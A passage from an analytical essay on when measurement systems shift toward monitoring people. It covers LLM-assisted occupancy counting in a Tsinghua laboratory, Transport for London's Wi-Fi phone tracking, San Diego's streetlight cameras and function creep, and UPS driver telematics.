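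The fourth method sent doubtful frames, such as those with an unusually high count, to a language model. The software accepted the model's correction only if the model's confidence exceeded the detector's by at least 0.15. The researchers tested LLaVA, which processed the images, and DeepSeek, which received only text, including the counts for that frame and its neighbours and the detector's confidence. DeepSeek did best, with an average error of 0.89 people, against 1.10 for the detector alone. The most accurate method therefore didn't track anyone's identity, though it still relied on a detector that processed the video.

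The study's best accuracy, 0.8824, and its best F1 score, 0.9320, measure something simpler than the count. They show how well the software labelled each frame as occupied or empty. Accuracy is the share of frames with the correct label. F1 combines precision, the share of frames labelled occupied that really were (0.9245 for DeepSeek), with recall, the share of occupied frames that the software found (0.9396):

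F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Method | Accuracy | F1 | Empty frames recognised | Simulated saving in heating and cooling energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 0.8125 | 0.8922 | 26% | 11.40% |
| With DeepSORT | 0.7964 | 0.8826 | 22% | 13.79% |
| With ByteTrack | 0.8193 | 0.8962 | 24% | 7.09% |
| With LLaVA | 0.8525 | 0.9152 | 40% | 15.67% |
| With DeepSeek | 0.8824 | 0.9320 | 54% | 17.94% |
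| Always answering "occupied" | 0.8571 | 0.9231 | 0% | – |

The last row is a baseline for these scores, a program that ignores the video and always answers "occupied". Because people were present in 86% of the frames, it would have beaten every method except DeepSeek. It would also have been useless for saving energy, which depends on noticing when the room is empty. The methods differ much more in how well they detect empty frames, and even DeepSeek missed 46% of them.

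The entropy of whether a frame is occupied is 0.59 bits. The information gain is 0.02 bits from the detector's label and 0.13 bits from DeepSeek's, about seven times as much, although accuracy rose by only seven percentage points. Even with DeepSeek, more than three-quarters of the uncertainty remains. The researchers pooled the frames into five-minute intervals before using them to control anything, which may have evened out some of the errors.

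The 17.94% saving comes from a simulation. The researchers entered the occupancy estimates into EnergyPlus, a widely used building-modelling program, and repeated the five days' patterns across a year of Beijing weather. Every five minutes, a simulated controller planned an hour ahead and updated the temperature settings, which it could relax when the laboratory was empty. With DeepSeek's estimates, heating and cooling used 12,803 kilowatt-hours a year. The baseline, which followed a fixed temperature schedule regardless of occupancy, used 15,603. A standard comfort model also predicted that 8.6% of occupants would be dissatisfied with the temperature, down from 10.5%.

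Some of this saving may be due to the controller. The baseline had neither the occupancy data nor the controller that looks ahead, and the researchers report no run of the same controller with only a timetable. That comparison would have been useful because the laboratory was consistently empty from 1 to 6 a.m., and a timer could have exploited that without any sensor.

More accurate labels didn't always save more energy, either. DeepSORT had the lowest accuracy but saved almost twice as much as ByteTrack. It mistook occupied frames for empty ones more often than any other method, so the simulated controller sometimes relaxed the temperature while people were at their desks. Predicted dissatisfaction rose to 13.3%.

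### How closely the case fits

The researchers, not an algorithm, chose the camera in this experiment, and they judged the methods on counting accuracy, stability, energy and comfort, so their objective was closer to value of information than to information gain. Otherwise, the experiment fits the pattern well. They chose to measure occupancy rather than predict it because irregular meetings and schedule changes limit what a model can learn from past patterns, and those are the conditions in which a live sensor is most useful. Privacy doesn't affect any method's score, though they mention the "perceived privacy advantages" of less direct sensors and propose adding privacy-preserving ones in future work.

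Their reasoning lacks the claim that occupants become more informative once a system has dealt with the physical causes. The narrative that Mahdavi and colleagues criticise includes it. Combining the two gives something very like the full drift argument, but the claim about physical causes has the weaker evidence.

### What a motion detector could save

When the simulated controller decided whether it could relax the temperature, it treated one person the same as ten. A perfectly reliable motion detector would have given it all the information it needed for that decision, and might have saved more than a camera that failed to recognize nearly half of the empty frames as empty. The count was also used to forecast how much the occupants' body heat would warm the room, but the researchers don't report how much this contributed. They also didn't test a motion detector, and a real one would make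 mistakes in a laboratory where people sit still for much of the day. We therefore don't know how much of the 17.94% saving a motion detector could have achieved, but the rule gives no reason to expect that share to be small.

Other simulations directly compare detecting presence with counting people. In *Nationwide HVAC Energy-Saving Potential Quantification for Office Buildings with Occupant-Centric Controls*, Pang, Chen and colleagues (2020) modelled medium and large offices in 16 US climate zones. Both kinds of sensor saved energy in most scenarios, but counting brought only "a marginal benefit" over detecting presence.

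Whether counting people saves more energy than detecting their presence can depend on the ventilation equipment. In *Energy Savings of Occupancy-Based Controls in Office Buildings* (2021), presence sensors saved 13% in a simulated office in Baltimore, with or without an economizer, a device that uses cool outdoor air in place of mechanical cooling. Counting people also saved 13% without an economizer, but saved 23% with one. A headcount is useful for ventilation because a fuller room needs more fresh air, and an anonymous count could have achieved the full 23%.

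In *Performance Evaluation of an Occupancy-Based HVAC Control System in an Office Building*, Lin, Casillas and colleagues (2023) found that occupancy-based control in a working building cut the running time of each air-handling unit by 2 hours and 35 minutes per weekday during the pandemic. Using a simulation, they estimated that a fully occupied building would save 6.1% of its total energy. This is closer to the Tsinghua result than it looks, because the 17.94% refers only to heating and cooling. Qaisar and colleagues note that heating, ventilation and air conditioning commonly account for 40–50% of energy use in commercial and institutional buildings, so a 17.94% saving there would be roughly 7–9% of the total.

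The energy savings can therefore justify checking whether a room is empty and, in some buildings, counting the people in it, but not identifying them. If a manager chooses video for this job, the more likely reasons are that the cameras are already on the ceiling and that cheaper sensors make too many mistakes.

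## Phone tracking on the London Underground

Transport for London (TfL), the public body that runs the Underground, sets the timetable and can see where its trains are. Before it tracked any phones, it also knew where passengers entered and left the network, because they tap a card at the ticket gates at both ends of a journey. TfL's chief data officer, Lauren Sager Weinstein, told Railway Technology that it collects 19 million ticketing transactions on a typical weekday. But ticket data doesn't show which route passengers take between the gates. Someone travelling from King's Cross to Waterloo might change trains at Oxford Circus or at Green Park, and the ticket record is the same either way.

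TfL used to fill this gap by asking and watching people. In CILT(UK)'s *WiFi trial to help give customers better journeys*, its technology chief, Shashi Verma, said TfL had relied on paper surveys and manual counting, which he called expensive. In an interview for Carey's *London improves journey estimates with passenger Wi-Fi data* (2019), Sager Weinstein recalled "people walking around with clipboards and timers". TfL estimated train crowding in 15-minute blocks, using surveys from days without disruption.

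### The 2016 pilot

Transport for London (TfL) began installing Wi-Fi in its stations in 2012 so that passengers could get online. From 21 November to 19 December 2016, it also recorded the signals that phones sent to 1,070 access points in 54 stations. TfL's *Pilot shows how WiFi data can improve Tube journeys* (2017) reports 509 million connection requests from 5.6 million devices, on about 42 million journeys.

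In the best-known result, passengers travelling from King's Cross to Waterloo took at least 18 different routes, and about 40% of them used neither of the two most popular ones. According to The Register's *London Tube tracking trial may make commuting less miserable* (2017), 32% went through Oxford Circus, 27% through Green Park and 15% through Leicester Square. Only 0.1% went through London Bridge, Bank and Liverpool Street.

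Given these shares, knowing where a passenger got on and off leaves between 2 and 3 bits of uncertainty about the route, depending on how the less popular routes divide the remaining 26%. TfL could probably have removed some of that uncertainty without tracking phones, because tickets also record times. A slow journey makes the quickest routes less likely, although the times wouldn't distinguish between two routes of similar length.

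The pilot also showed how people walk through stations. At Euston, 68% of passengers changing from one Northern line platform to the southbound Victoria line used the fastest route, which took one to three minutes. The others took longer routes of three to five minutes, and The Register suggested that better signs would help. At Oxford Circus, the ticket gates don't record the many passengers who change trains at rush hour without leaving the station.

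### How TfL follows a phone

A phone with Wi-Fi on keeps searching for networks. Each search request carries a MAC address, a 12-character code that identifies the device, and a nearby access point picks it up. TfL knows where every access point is, so it can tell when the phone was on a particular platform or in a particular ticket hall.

TfL stores a scrambled code instead of the address. Its software makes the code with a hash function, which can turn any text into such a code. The same text always produces the same code, and there is no practical way to calculate the text from the code. Hashing alone is weak protection, because only about 281 trillion MAC addresses are possible, and someone with fast computers could hash them all and look for matches. The software therefore combines each address with a secret value before hashing it, so an outsider without the secret can't do this.

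As long as TfL keeps the same secret, a phone gets the same code every time. If one code appears at King's Cross at 8:31, Oxford Circus at 8:42 and Waterloo at 8:55, the software can join the three readings into a journey. If TfL changed the secret at 8:40, the readings would seem to come from two phones, and the software could not reconstruct the full journey.

### Why the data are not anonymous

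Data are *pseudonymous* when a code replaces a person's identity but still links that person's records. They are *anonymous* when nobody can reasonably connect them to a person. Olejnik points out in *Privacy of London Tube Wifi Tracking* that TfL used both words for the pilot data. He quotes TfL's argument that the data were anonymous because nobody knew the secret value, called a salt, and TfL destroyed it on the day collection ended.

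While the salt existed, anyone able to use it could have hashed the address of a known phone and looked up its journeys. Olejnik, a privacy researcher, concluded that TfL could easily have reversed the scheme during that time. Destroying the salt prevented this, but each phone's journeys over the four weeks remained linked. Someone who knew a colleague's usual two stations and one unusual trip might be able to identify the colleague's record and see every other journey in it.

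The Register reported that TfL discarded the salt at the end of each day, which would have broken up these records every night. That conflicts with the passage Olejnik quotes and with TfL's totals. The pilot recorded 7.5 journeys per device, which is believable over four weeks. With a new salt every day, each phone would have counted as a new device every morning, and 7.5 journeys in a day is far too many for a typical passenger.

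Several people asked TfL for the data it held about them, and it refused. It said it could no longer process a known address as it had during the pilot. Olejnik doubted this was true while TfL still had the salt.

### Permanent collection

TfL started collecting the data permanently on 8 July 2019, at more than 260 stations, as it had announced (TfL 2019). It added some Elizabeth line stations in May 2022. TfL's *Wi-Fi data collection* describes two rounds of hashing, one with a single secret value and the other with a different random value for each address. TfL keeps its hashing key so that it can study patterns over time. It holds individual device records for two years and then keeps only totals. It now calls the data pseudonymised, and accepts that if someone gave it a phone's address, it could technically find the matching code. It still refuses requests for access, arguing that an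 address doesn't prove who was carrying the phone.

The permanent scheme is narrower in one respect, as TfL follows only devices that have signed up for station Wi-Fi and strips the addresses from all other requests. It does so because most modern phones send out a random address when they search for networks, and reveal the real one only to a network they have signed up to. The restriction protects many passengers, but TfL loses little information, since a changing address is of little use for following anyone.

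Carey reports that by November 2019 TfL had analysed 2.7 billion pieces of data and found that it could improve its advice on journeys involving 55 stations, partly by correcting the time allowed for changing lines. TfL's app also uses the data to show how busy each station is in near real time. TfL's undated web page *2016 pilot of Wi-Fi data collection* refers to the collection in the present tense.

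### Notices, opting out and advertising

During the pilot, TfL put up signs saying that it was collecting Wi-Fi data to improve services, provide better travel information and help prioritise investment. The digital rights organisation Open Rights Group objected in *TfL needs to give passengers the full picture on WiFi collection scheme* that the signs didn't mention tracking people's movements or setting advertising prices, and didn't explain how to opt out. To opt out, passengers had to switch off Wi-Fi on every device they carried, including a laptop in sleep mode in a bag. At London Bridge the signs were near the ticket barriers, so the access points could have detected a passenger's phone before the passenger reached the signs.

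TfL maintained that it had communicated clearly and that anyone who wanted to opt out "simply needed to turn off their WiFi". For the permanent scheme, it planned signs modelled on its CCTV notices, which direct passengers to a web page for details. Switching off Wi-Fi is still the main way to opt out, but passengers can also send an objection to TfL's data protection officer, and TfL now automatically excludes those who never sign up for the Wi-Fi.

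The campaign group Big Brother Watch told Carey that people should be concerned when an organisation monitors their devices without consent. Sager Weinstein answered such worries by saying that TfL looks at "groups of people, not the individuals". That describes how TfL uses the data, but its software first has to follow individual phones to count how many people take each route.

TfL discussed both the pilot and the permanent scheme with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. In Computer Weekly's *TfL launches wireless device tracking to gather Tube data*, an ICO spokesperson said that organisations must inform people clearly, avoid collecting too much data and reduce the risk of identifying anyone. The spokesperson also said the ICO had discussed the law with TfL, which does not mean it approved the scheme.

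TfL also wanted to make money from the data. Netimperative's *TFL denies plans to sell London tube passenger’s wi-fi data to advertisers* (2017) describes internal documents, obtained by Sky News, in which TfL hoped for £322 million of advertising revenue over eight years from knowing how many people passed each advert. TfL replied that it had no intention of selling personal data and would only use the data to put adverts and shops where more people walk. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2019), TfL later told the regulator that it had invested nearly £1 million in data projects to sell more advertising, and that most of this went towards understanding Wi-Fi connections. TfL now gives its advertising partner estimates of how many people pass an advert, but no records of individual journeys.

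### From phones to cameras

From October 2022 to September 2023, TfL tested software that analysed live images from existing security cameras at Willesden Green, a station in north-west London. TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review* explains that staff narrowed 77 possible uses to 11. The software counted people entering and leaving, and alerted staff if someone was on the track, carrying a weapon or sitting on a bench for more than ten minutes. Under the original rules, it blurred all faces, kept images for 14 days and did not use facial recognition.

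After about six months, TfL extended the trial and added requirements for dealing with fare evasion. It now wanted unblurred faces, a way to link incidents involving the same person, and permission to keep images of repeat offenders for longer. TfL could count people jumping the barriers without seeing their faces, but it might well need a face to catch someone who did it every week. Identity had added nothing to a forecast of an office's energy use, but it became informative here because TfL now wanted to catch repeat fare evaders.

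According to Time Out's *AI is being used to catch fare dodgers on the London Underground* (2023), TfL's director of security, Siwan Hayward, insisted that the technology was not a facial recognition tool, and TfL planned to extend it to more stations. A later trial at Custom House station, on the Docklands Light Railway, has the narrower purpose of detecting people and objects on the rails, according to Enfield Dispatch's *TfL considers using AI to improve passenger safety on platforms*.

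The police have separately brought facial recognition into the Underground. British Transport Police's *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations* announced a first deployment at Victoria on 11 August 2026, as part of a wider railway trial. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by late September the trial had scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of about £320,000, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

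### Did TfL drift toward measuring people?

TfL's pilot only partly fits the drift argument, because TfL was trying to learn about people from the start. TfL's *WiFi trial to help give customers better journeys* (2016) describes the aim as understanding how people move through stations and how crowding develops. Ticket gates already measured passengers roughly, so the pilot made that measurement more detailed rather than shifting from machines to people. The pilot does resemble the drift argument in other ways. TfL could already track its trains, the missing variable was a human choice, and TfL said that tickets and paper surveys could not have detected some of the results.

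Cost and convenience explain TfL's choice of Wi-Fi data at least as well as the information it offered. TfL's staff made the choice, and no algorithm ranked the data against other sources. The access points were already in place and looked far more cost-effective than surveys. The claim that surveys could not have found the same things also seems too strong, at least for routes, because a survey can ask passengers which way they went. TfL's more detailed explanation is that surveys are expensive and cover only the day they take place.

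### Would volunteers have been enough?

Before the pilot, Neal Lathia had tried to study the same journeys with volunteers. *Crowdsourcing in the London underground with wifi data* (Lathia, 2017) describes an Android app that recorded which station access points a phone could detect. Only 34 people agreed to take part, but their phones produced over 100,000 usable scans. The scans showed that just 2% of trips from Pimlico to Victoria went the wrong way first, through Green Park. Lathia found that many of TfL's results agreed with his own, though he expected TfL's data to have much better coverage and detail.

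Volunteers could have been enough to study a single pair of stations. If 1,000 randomly chosen passengers had reported their routes from King's Cross to Waterloo, the 40% figure would probably have been accurate to within three percentage points. They would need to be 1,000 different people, because 34 commuters repeating their usual trips would provide little more information than one trip from each. People who install a tracking app may also travel differently from everyone else, although TfL's method has a similar problem because it misses people who never use the Wi-Fi.

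Covering the whole network is much harder. With 260 stations there are more than 67,000 possible trips from one station to another, and 1,000 reports on each would require 67 million journeys, more than the pilot recorded. Live crowding is also difficult to measure with volunteers. If 1% of passengers volunteered, a platform with 500 people on it would have about five volunteers, but the number would often be three or seven by chance. Measuring crowding only requires a count, though, which a sensor can supply without following anyone from station to station.

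An outsider would also struggle to run such a project. TfL refused to give Lathia the identifiers of its access points, citing security, so his app had to ask volunteers where they were. When someone else requested a similar list in 2018, TfL refused again, and the ICO upheld the refusal because other companies could have used the list to compete for TfL's advertising income. TfL could recruit volunteers far more easily, for example by asking for consent when people sign up for the Wi-Fi.

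Even without volunteers, TfL could have counted routes while keeping much less data about each passenger. Counting routes only requires linking the readings from a single journey, so changing the secret value every night, when most of the network is closed, would have given almost the same result. Keeping the same secret value for longer lets TfL compare regular passengers with occasional ones, which is one of its stated reasons for collecting the data.

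## San Diego's streetlight sensors

San Diego's sensors began as an addition to a lighting project, whereas TfL set out to learn about passengers. On 13 December 2016, the city council unanimously approved a contract with GE Current, a General Electric subsidiary, for energy-efficient streetlights, some with sensors attached. Voice of San Diego, a local news site, reports that General Electric offered a $30 million loan, which the city would repay over 13 years from its energy savings.

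The City of San Diego's *"Smart Streetlights" to be Deployed in San Diego* promised a 60% cut in the lights' energy costs. It also announced 3,200 sensors that could direct drivers to open parking spaces, track carbon emissions, help first responders and identify junctions that needed improving for pedestrians and cyclists. The San Diego City Attorney's Office's *Report on Intelligent Cities Street Lights* (2020) puts the number at about 4,200, but it also mentions a final phase of 1,000 still to come, which would explain the difference. The number of new lights also differs, from 14,000 in the announcement to about 8,600 in the report.

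### What the units recorded

Each unit had two video cameras, two acoustic sensors, a processor and half a terabyte of storage, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *San Diego's Police Are Using Video from 'Smart' Streetlights*. Other instruments measured temperature, pressure, humidity, vibration and magnetic fields.

Every five minutes, the unit converted its readings into codes and sent them to the city's cloud storage, where anyone could use them. In an example from the City Attorney's Office, the video might show a red Subaru, but the code recorded only that a vehicle of a certain size had passed at a certain time, speed and direction. The video stayed on the unit for five days before new footage overwrote it. The microphones measured sound levels and didn't capture speech.

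The city owned the video and the codes. GE Current owned the "processed data", which meant its analyses of matters such as congestion and parking, and the software behind them. Goodman and Paul (2020), in *San Diego, Street Smarts and Surveillance*, criticised the city for not controlling the data tightly, because the contract let the company use its analyses and make them available to others. GE and the city both denied that the company had sold any data.

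The traffic codes didn't require anyone to keep the video. Portland, Oregon, used the same hardware and software for planning and retained no footage. In November 2019, the City Attorney's Office told San Diego's council that the city could do the same by setting the storage time to zero.

### How the police found the cameras

In August 2018, detectives looking for video of a killing in downtown San Diego noticed a camera in a streetlamp, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). The city's sustainability department said it had chosen the camera locations solely for their value in planning, and the police had no part in the choice.

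The police were soon using the footage regularly. The City Attorney's Office lists the first 246 cases in which they sought it, including 44 homicides or attempted homicides, 79 traffic incidents such as fatal collisions and hit-and-runs, and 11 cases of vandalism. The department wrote its own rules for the cameras in March 2019, seven months after its first request. To protect privacy, the rules prohibited equipping the streetlights with facial recognition or licence-plate readers.

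Two councilmen who had voted for the project, Scott Sherman and Chris Cate, told Voice of San Diego that they hadn't known about the police access. Cate recalled being told at a briefing that law enforcement couldn't get the raw video. But the ordinance they approved listed public safety as a possible use, and one page of the accompanying documents listed "Surveillance" and "Gun Shot Detection" alongside "Parking". The hearings lasted only a few minutes, and members asked mostly about maintenance and the loan's interest rate.

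The city had little success using the sensors for planning. CalTax's *Waste, Fraud, & Mismanagement* (2020), summarising another Voice of San Diego investigation, reports that only about a dozen of more than 3,000 sensors were producing data on pedestrians. The parking data showed how many cars entered and left an area, but drivers needed to know which spaces were free. City officials told Voice of San Diego that they lacked expertise and had recently hired a data scientist.

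On 30 June 2020, the traffic and mobility data stopped altogether. The city was renegotiating the contract and didn't want to pay for the service in the meantime. Ubicquia, which had bought the technology from GE Current in May, offered to keep the video available to the police for free, and the mayor accepted. Voice of San Diego wrote that the sensors had become "officially and exclusively a tool for local police". Earlier that summer, the police had accessed the cameras at least 35 times to look for evidence against people accused of crimes during the Black Lives Matter protests.

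In September 2020, amid public opposition, Mayor Kevin Faulconer ordered the sensors turned off until the council passed rules for them. Goodman and Paul reported that the city apparently couldn't disable the cameras without turning off the lights, and that the vendor wouldn't fix this until the city paid what it owed.

### The ordinance and the second set of cameras

The council passed its surveillance ordinance in August 2022. A department that wants to use a surveillance technology must write an impact report and a use policy, then present them at public meetings. A Privacy Advisory Board of nine volunteers reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation. The council makes the decision and reviews each approved technology every year. CBS 8 reports that the ordinance exempts police officers working on federal task forces.

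City staff identified more than 300 technologies already in use, and a mayoral adviser calculated that presenting each one in all nine council districts would take about 2,700 meetings. Wray (2023), in *San Diego extends deadline for surveillance technology review by three years*, reported that none had completed the review process by July 2023, when the council extended the deadline by three years. Without the extension, departments would probably have had to stop using many of the technologies.

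The first technology authorised was a new set of streetlight cameras, this time for the police and combined with licence-plate readers from Flock Safety. The advisory board recommended rejecting the proposal, citing a lack of meaningful information. On 1 August 2023, the council approved the cameras 7–2 and the plate readers 6–3, according to Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras*. The City of San Diego's *Crime-Solving Cameras First to Receive Authorization Under Surveillance Ordinance* (2023) announced final approval of a five-year contract on 14 November.

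| | 2016 project | 2023 project |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Energy savings, parking, traffic and environmental data | Criminal investigations |
| Size | About 3,200 units | 500 units |
| Basis for choosing locations | Value for city planning | Violent crime data and advice from police units |
| Video storage | 5 days | 15 days |
| Licence-plate records | None | 30 days |
| Traffic and pedestrian counts | A main use | Possible, but not planned |

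The San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Use Policy* says the cameras' primary purpose is to help investigate violent crimes and serious traffic offences. In the 2016 plan, public safety was one of several uses. According to the new policy, the equipment could also count vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, but the city wasn't considering this under the proposed contract.

### What the ordinance stopped

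For three years, the ordinance slowed the police project and made it more public but did not stop it. In November 2025, the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) found that neither Flock nor the police were complying with the ordinance, and urged the council to suspend the plate readers until the police had revised their annual report. The council still renewed all 54 of the police department's surveillance technologies on 9 December. KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025) reports votes of 6–2 for the streetlight cameras and 5–3 for the plate readers, and unanimous votes for the other 52.

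Eleven months later, the council reversed its decision. On 12 November 2026, news broke that the police had used plate readers in an internal investigation to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim with whom he allegedly had a relationship. Four days later, the council voted unanimously to end the use of plate readers and 5–2 to withdraw authorisation for the streetlight cameras. It kept dozens of other police technologies, according to *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026), local NBC coverage reposted by PANA, a group that campaigned against the cameras. *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras* (Ludy, 2026) reports that officers, apart from two administrators, lost access to the systems the day after the vote, and that the city plans to remove the plate readers by 1 February 2027.

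The yearly review let the council end the five-year contract early, but the council had kept the cameras running after the 2025 review. The politics changed when two council members withdrew their support after the tracking came to light. A third had already done so in October, citing fears that federal immigration authorities were using Flock cameras. PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a repost of KPBS coverage, notes that a majority had voted to continue the contract five months before the unanimous vote.

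### Benefits and harms

The San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Impact Report* covers 400 cases in which officers used the original cameras. The department says it could not have solved 100 of them without the technology, and that the footage significantly helped in another 100. The footage may or may not have made a difference in the remaining 200. The department calls this a success rate of about 50%. Officers investigated roughly 500,000 crimes over the same period, but the department says it reserved the cameras for serious ones.

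The police credit the newer plate readers with assisting more than 600 investigations and more than 420 arrests, and with recovering at least 20 firearms and $5.8 million in stolen property. These figures don't show how many of the arrests officers would have made anyway. Still, Sean Elo-Rivera, a council member who voted against the readers, said he wouldn't deny that they were effective. Some footage also cleared people of blame. After one fatal crash, the driver at fault accused the other driver, whose wife had died, but the video showed that the accusation was false.

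Critics point to unauthorised access to the licence plate data. Tamrat reports in the local newspaper Voice & Viewpoint that outside agencies gained such access nearly 13,000 times in under three weeks, beginning in December 2023. The police department's annual report for 2024 nonetheless stated that there had been no unauthorised access. Police chief Scott Wahl later called this "an honest miss".

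The same annual report acknowledged sharing plate data with federal agencies, including Customs and Border Protection, although California law prohibits it. The police said they had shared the data only for criminal investigations unrelated to immigration. The cameras and readers had cost nearly $5 million by the end of 2025. None of these figures measures how many people suffered harm, and some of the harm critics describe, such as immigrants' fear of driving past a camera, would be hard to count.

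The internal investigations also went beyond what the police had told the public. In their impact report, the police had said that officers would use information from the streetlights, including the plate readers, only after a qualifying crime. In 2026, the department said it had used plate readers in six investigations of alleged employee misconduct, and that its policy allowed this.

### Function creep and drift

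*Function creep* is the use of a system for purposes beyond the one its owners approved. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Each new use can look like a small extension of the last, even though the system ends up doing a different kind of job.

Goodman and Paul argue that San Diego is also the opposite of function creep, because the contract allowed access to photos and video from the start. The council can fairly be criticized for missing this, since it could have read the contract. But Koops's definition concerns what the system properly does. Officials had presented the system as a way to count cars, and it became a way to identify suspects before most of the public had noticed. The police later extended it again by adding the plate readers that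 their own 2019 rules had prohibited.

San Diego's streetlight sensors are a case of function creep, because the police used the existing measurements to learn about a new target. Drift can also end with cameras pointed at people, but it happens when a system adds measurements of people that are expected to give more information about its original target.

A detective with eight equally likely suspects has 3 bits of uncertainty. Clear footage of the killer's face could remove all 3, while a count of passing cars would remove almost none. A system that chose its sensors to predict traffic would need the car count and gain nothing from recording faces, but it could still choose a camera because cameras count cars well. Anyone who later wanted faces could find them in the footage if it had been kept.

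Convenience and police demand explain San Diego's case better than the drift argument does. The city bought a general-purpose sensor as part of a lighting deal, and a camera was a convenient way to do several planning jobs at once. Once the sensors were on the poles, the police could use the video without buying or installing their own cameras. Goodman and Paul cite a report that the police were willing to pay $7 million to keep the network running for a few years. The drift argument requires a system that first models the physical processes and then calculates that people are the most informative thing to measure. No system in San Diego made that calculation, and the city never got reliable parking data.

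The 2023 project fits the drift argument somewhat better, because the police had a settled target and chose equipment and locations to suit it. A plate reader can identify a car that ordinary video shows only as a red Subaru. But the police were looking for particular people from the start, so, as in London, they were measuring people in more detail rather than turning to them after modelling something else.

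## Delivery vans and their drivers

In 2008 the American parcel company UPS began testing telematics on its delivery vans. Telematics combines vehicle sensors and satellite positioning with a radio link that sends the company the readings. UPS set out early on to measure both its vans and their drivers, whereas San Diego's police came across their cameras almost by chance. Automotive Fleet's *Telematics Sensor-Equipped Trucks Help UPS Control Costs* (2010) reports that UPS tested the system on 1,500 vans and planned to equip more than 22,000, nearly a quarter of the fleet, by the end of 2010.

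### From engine parts to drivers

The system captured more than 200 kinds of data, some of which, such as oil pressure and engine speed, described only the machine. UPS had previously serviced its vans at regular intervals, regardless of mileage. The trade journalist Greg Basich explained in 2011 that with readings from individual components, mechanics could wait to service a part until its readings went outside the normal range. They also learned that they had sometimes replaced fuel injectors when a van needed only an inexpensive O-ring. Automotive Fleet's *UPS Cuts PM Intervals in Half with Telematics* (2014) reports that over five years, preventive inspections fell from 240,000 to 120,000 a year.

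The vans also recorded what the driver did, including idling, seat-belt use and how often the driver reversed. According to Michigan Public's *To Increase Productivity, UPS Monitors Drivers' Every Move* (2014), they recorded to the second when the driver opened or closed the door and started the engine. *Sustainability @ UPS* (Guernsey, 2011), a UPS slide deck, lists vehicle diagnostics, safety, dispatch, driver performance and work measurement as uses for one system.

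Even before UPS put these sensors on its vans, each driver carried a handheld computer that logged deliveries and breaks. In 2007 UPS fired Ron Revels, who had entered a one-hour lunch in his computer and then cut it short to reach business customers in time. Teamsters for Democratic Union, which campaigns for reform within the drivers' union, describes the case in *Language Needed to Protect UPS Drivers from Spy Technology* (2007).

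### What UPS gained

UPS spokespeople gave Automotive Fleet the first results in 2010. Drivers idled for 15 minutes less a day, which saved 25 gallons of fuel per driver a year. Seat-belt use at test sites rose from 98% to 99.8%, and reversing fell by 25% once UPS told drivers how often they did it. The company described no comparison group, so other changes over the same period may explain some of the improvement. Drivers still idled for an average of 48 minutes a day in 2012, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

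*Telematics at UPS* (Watson, Boudreau and colleagues, 2010) credits the programme with better safety, fewer miles driven, lower emissions and cheaper maintenance, and describes it as using information "to motivate change". Co-author Jack Levis worked for UPS, so the article is partly the company's own account.

Levis later estimated that one minute per driver per day adds up to $14.5 million a year. UPS expected the 15-minute cut in idling to save 1.4 million gallons a year across its US delivery vans, worth $4.2 million at $3 a gallon. One minute of each driver's day was therefore worth more than three times as much as the fuel saved by cutting 15 minutes of idling, so UPS had a much stronger financial reason to study how drivers spent their time than how long their engines idled.

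Some of the time savings required no pressure on drivers. Levis's team found that unlocking the van with a key slowed drivers down, so UPS gave them a push-button fob. Software also determined how each van was loaded and the order of its deliveries. Bill Earle, a driver in rural Pennsylvania, told Michigan Public that his typical day had grown from around 90 deliveries to about 120.

### How managers used the printouts

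Teamsters for a Democratic Union (2009) warned drivers during the trial that every minute would be like having a supervisor on board. The group's *Download a Sample Printout from UPS's New Spyware* gives an example with 14 pages of data on one driver for one day. For each stop, the system calculated an "over-allowed" figure, the time the driver took beyond the company's allowance.

UPS managers printed stop-by-stop reports and questioned drivers about them, according to Teamsters for a Democratic Union (2010). The group advised drivers to bring a union steward, keep a daily log and never guess at the reason for a delay. The contract prevented UPS from firing a driver solely because of tracking data, except in cases of dishonesty. In *No Protection from New Technology and Production Harassment* (2010), the group complained that managers used this exception to fire drivers for "lying" when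 they gave a wrong answer about a petty violation. It also said that managers used telematics to threaten discipline and demand more stops.

The group was attacking the union's leaders at the time and had a motive to make the contract look weak. But UPS has since conceded part of the complaint. In the Teamsters' *National Master United Parcel Service Agreement* (2023), the company admits to past problems with the use of technology. The agreement bars discipline based solely on tracking data, again except for dishonesty. Dishonesty now requires an intention to defraud, and does not include merely failing to remember what the technology recorded.

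The shift from machines to people is easier to see at the US Postal Service. It justified its telematics by citing fuel savings and better maintenance. Early reports covered problems such as flat batteries and low oil pressure, though some already covered idling and reversing. In June 2025 Christopher Jackson of NALC, the letter carriers' union, wrote that managers were using a newer report on unworn seat belts to discipline carriers. In one case, the van in the report hadn't been driven at the time. New York City has gone further and published a table that links types of vehicle alert to counselling or discipline.

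### Measuring to predict and measuring to control

Once a company knows the van and the route, the driver may well be the largest remaining source of variation in cost. *Study of the Impact of a Telematics System* (Boodlal and Chiang, 2014), written for the US transport department, cites an estimate that fuel consumption can differ by up to 35% between a good driver and a poor one. A sensor that records driving would then score very high on the earlier formula for information gain. But a company can give its drivers instructions, which it can't do with the weather, and that changes the value of the measurement.

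Suppose a manager oversees two drivers. Ana idles for exactly 60 minutes every day, as the manager knows from last year's records. Ben idles for 20 minutes on half of all days and 40 on the others. A meter on Ana's van would add no information about each day's idling, while one on Ben's would add 1 bit. But if the manager can get both drivers down to 20 minutes, Ana saves 40 minutes a day and Ben saves 10 on average. A system that maximises information gain would put the meter on Ben's van, even though a manager who wanted to save fuel would put it on Ana's to check that she was keeping to 20 minutes.

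Value of information accounts for part of this difference. A report on idling helps a supervisor decide whom to coach, just as the boiler meter helped a manager decide when to call an engineer. But that calculation assumed that the reading itself changes nothing, and a boiler doesn't run better because it has a meter. A driver who knows that the van is counting may reverse less before any supervisor has opened the report. The value of monitoring drivers is therefore

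expected cost without monitoring − expected cost with monitoring,

where monitoring can change the drivers' behaviour as well as the supervisor's decisions. The cost of the equipment counts on the second side.

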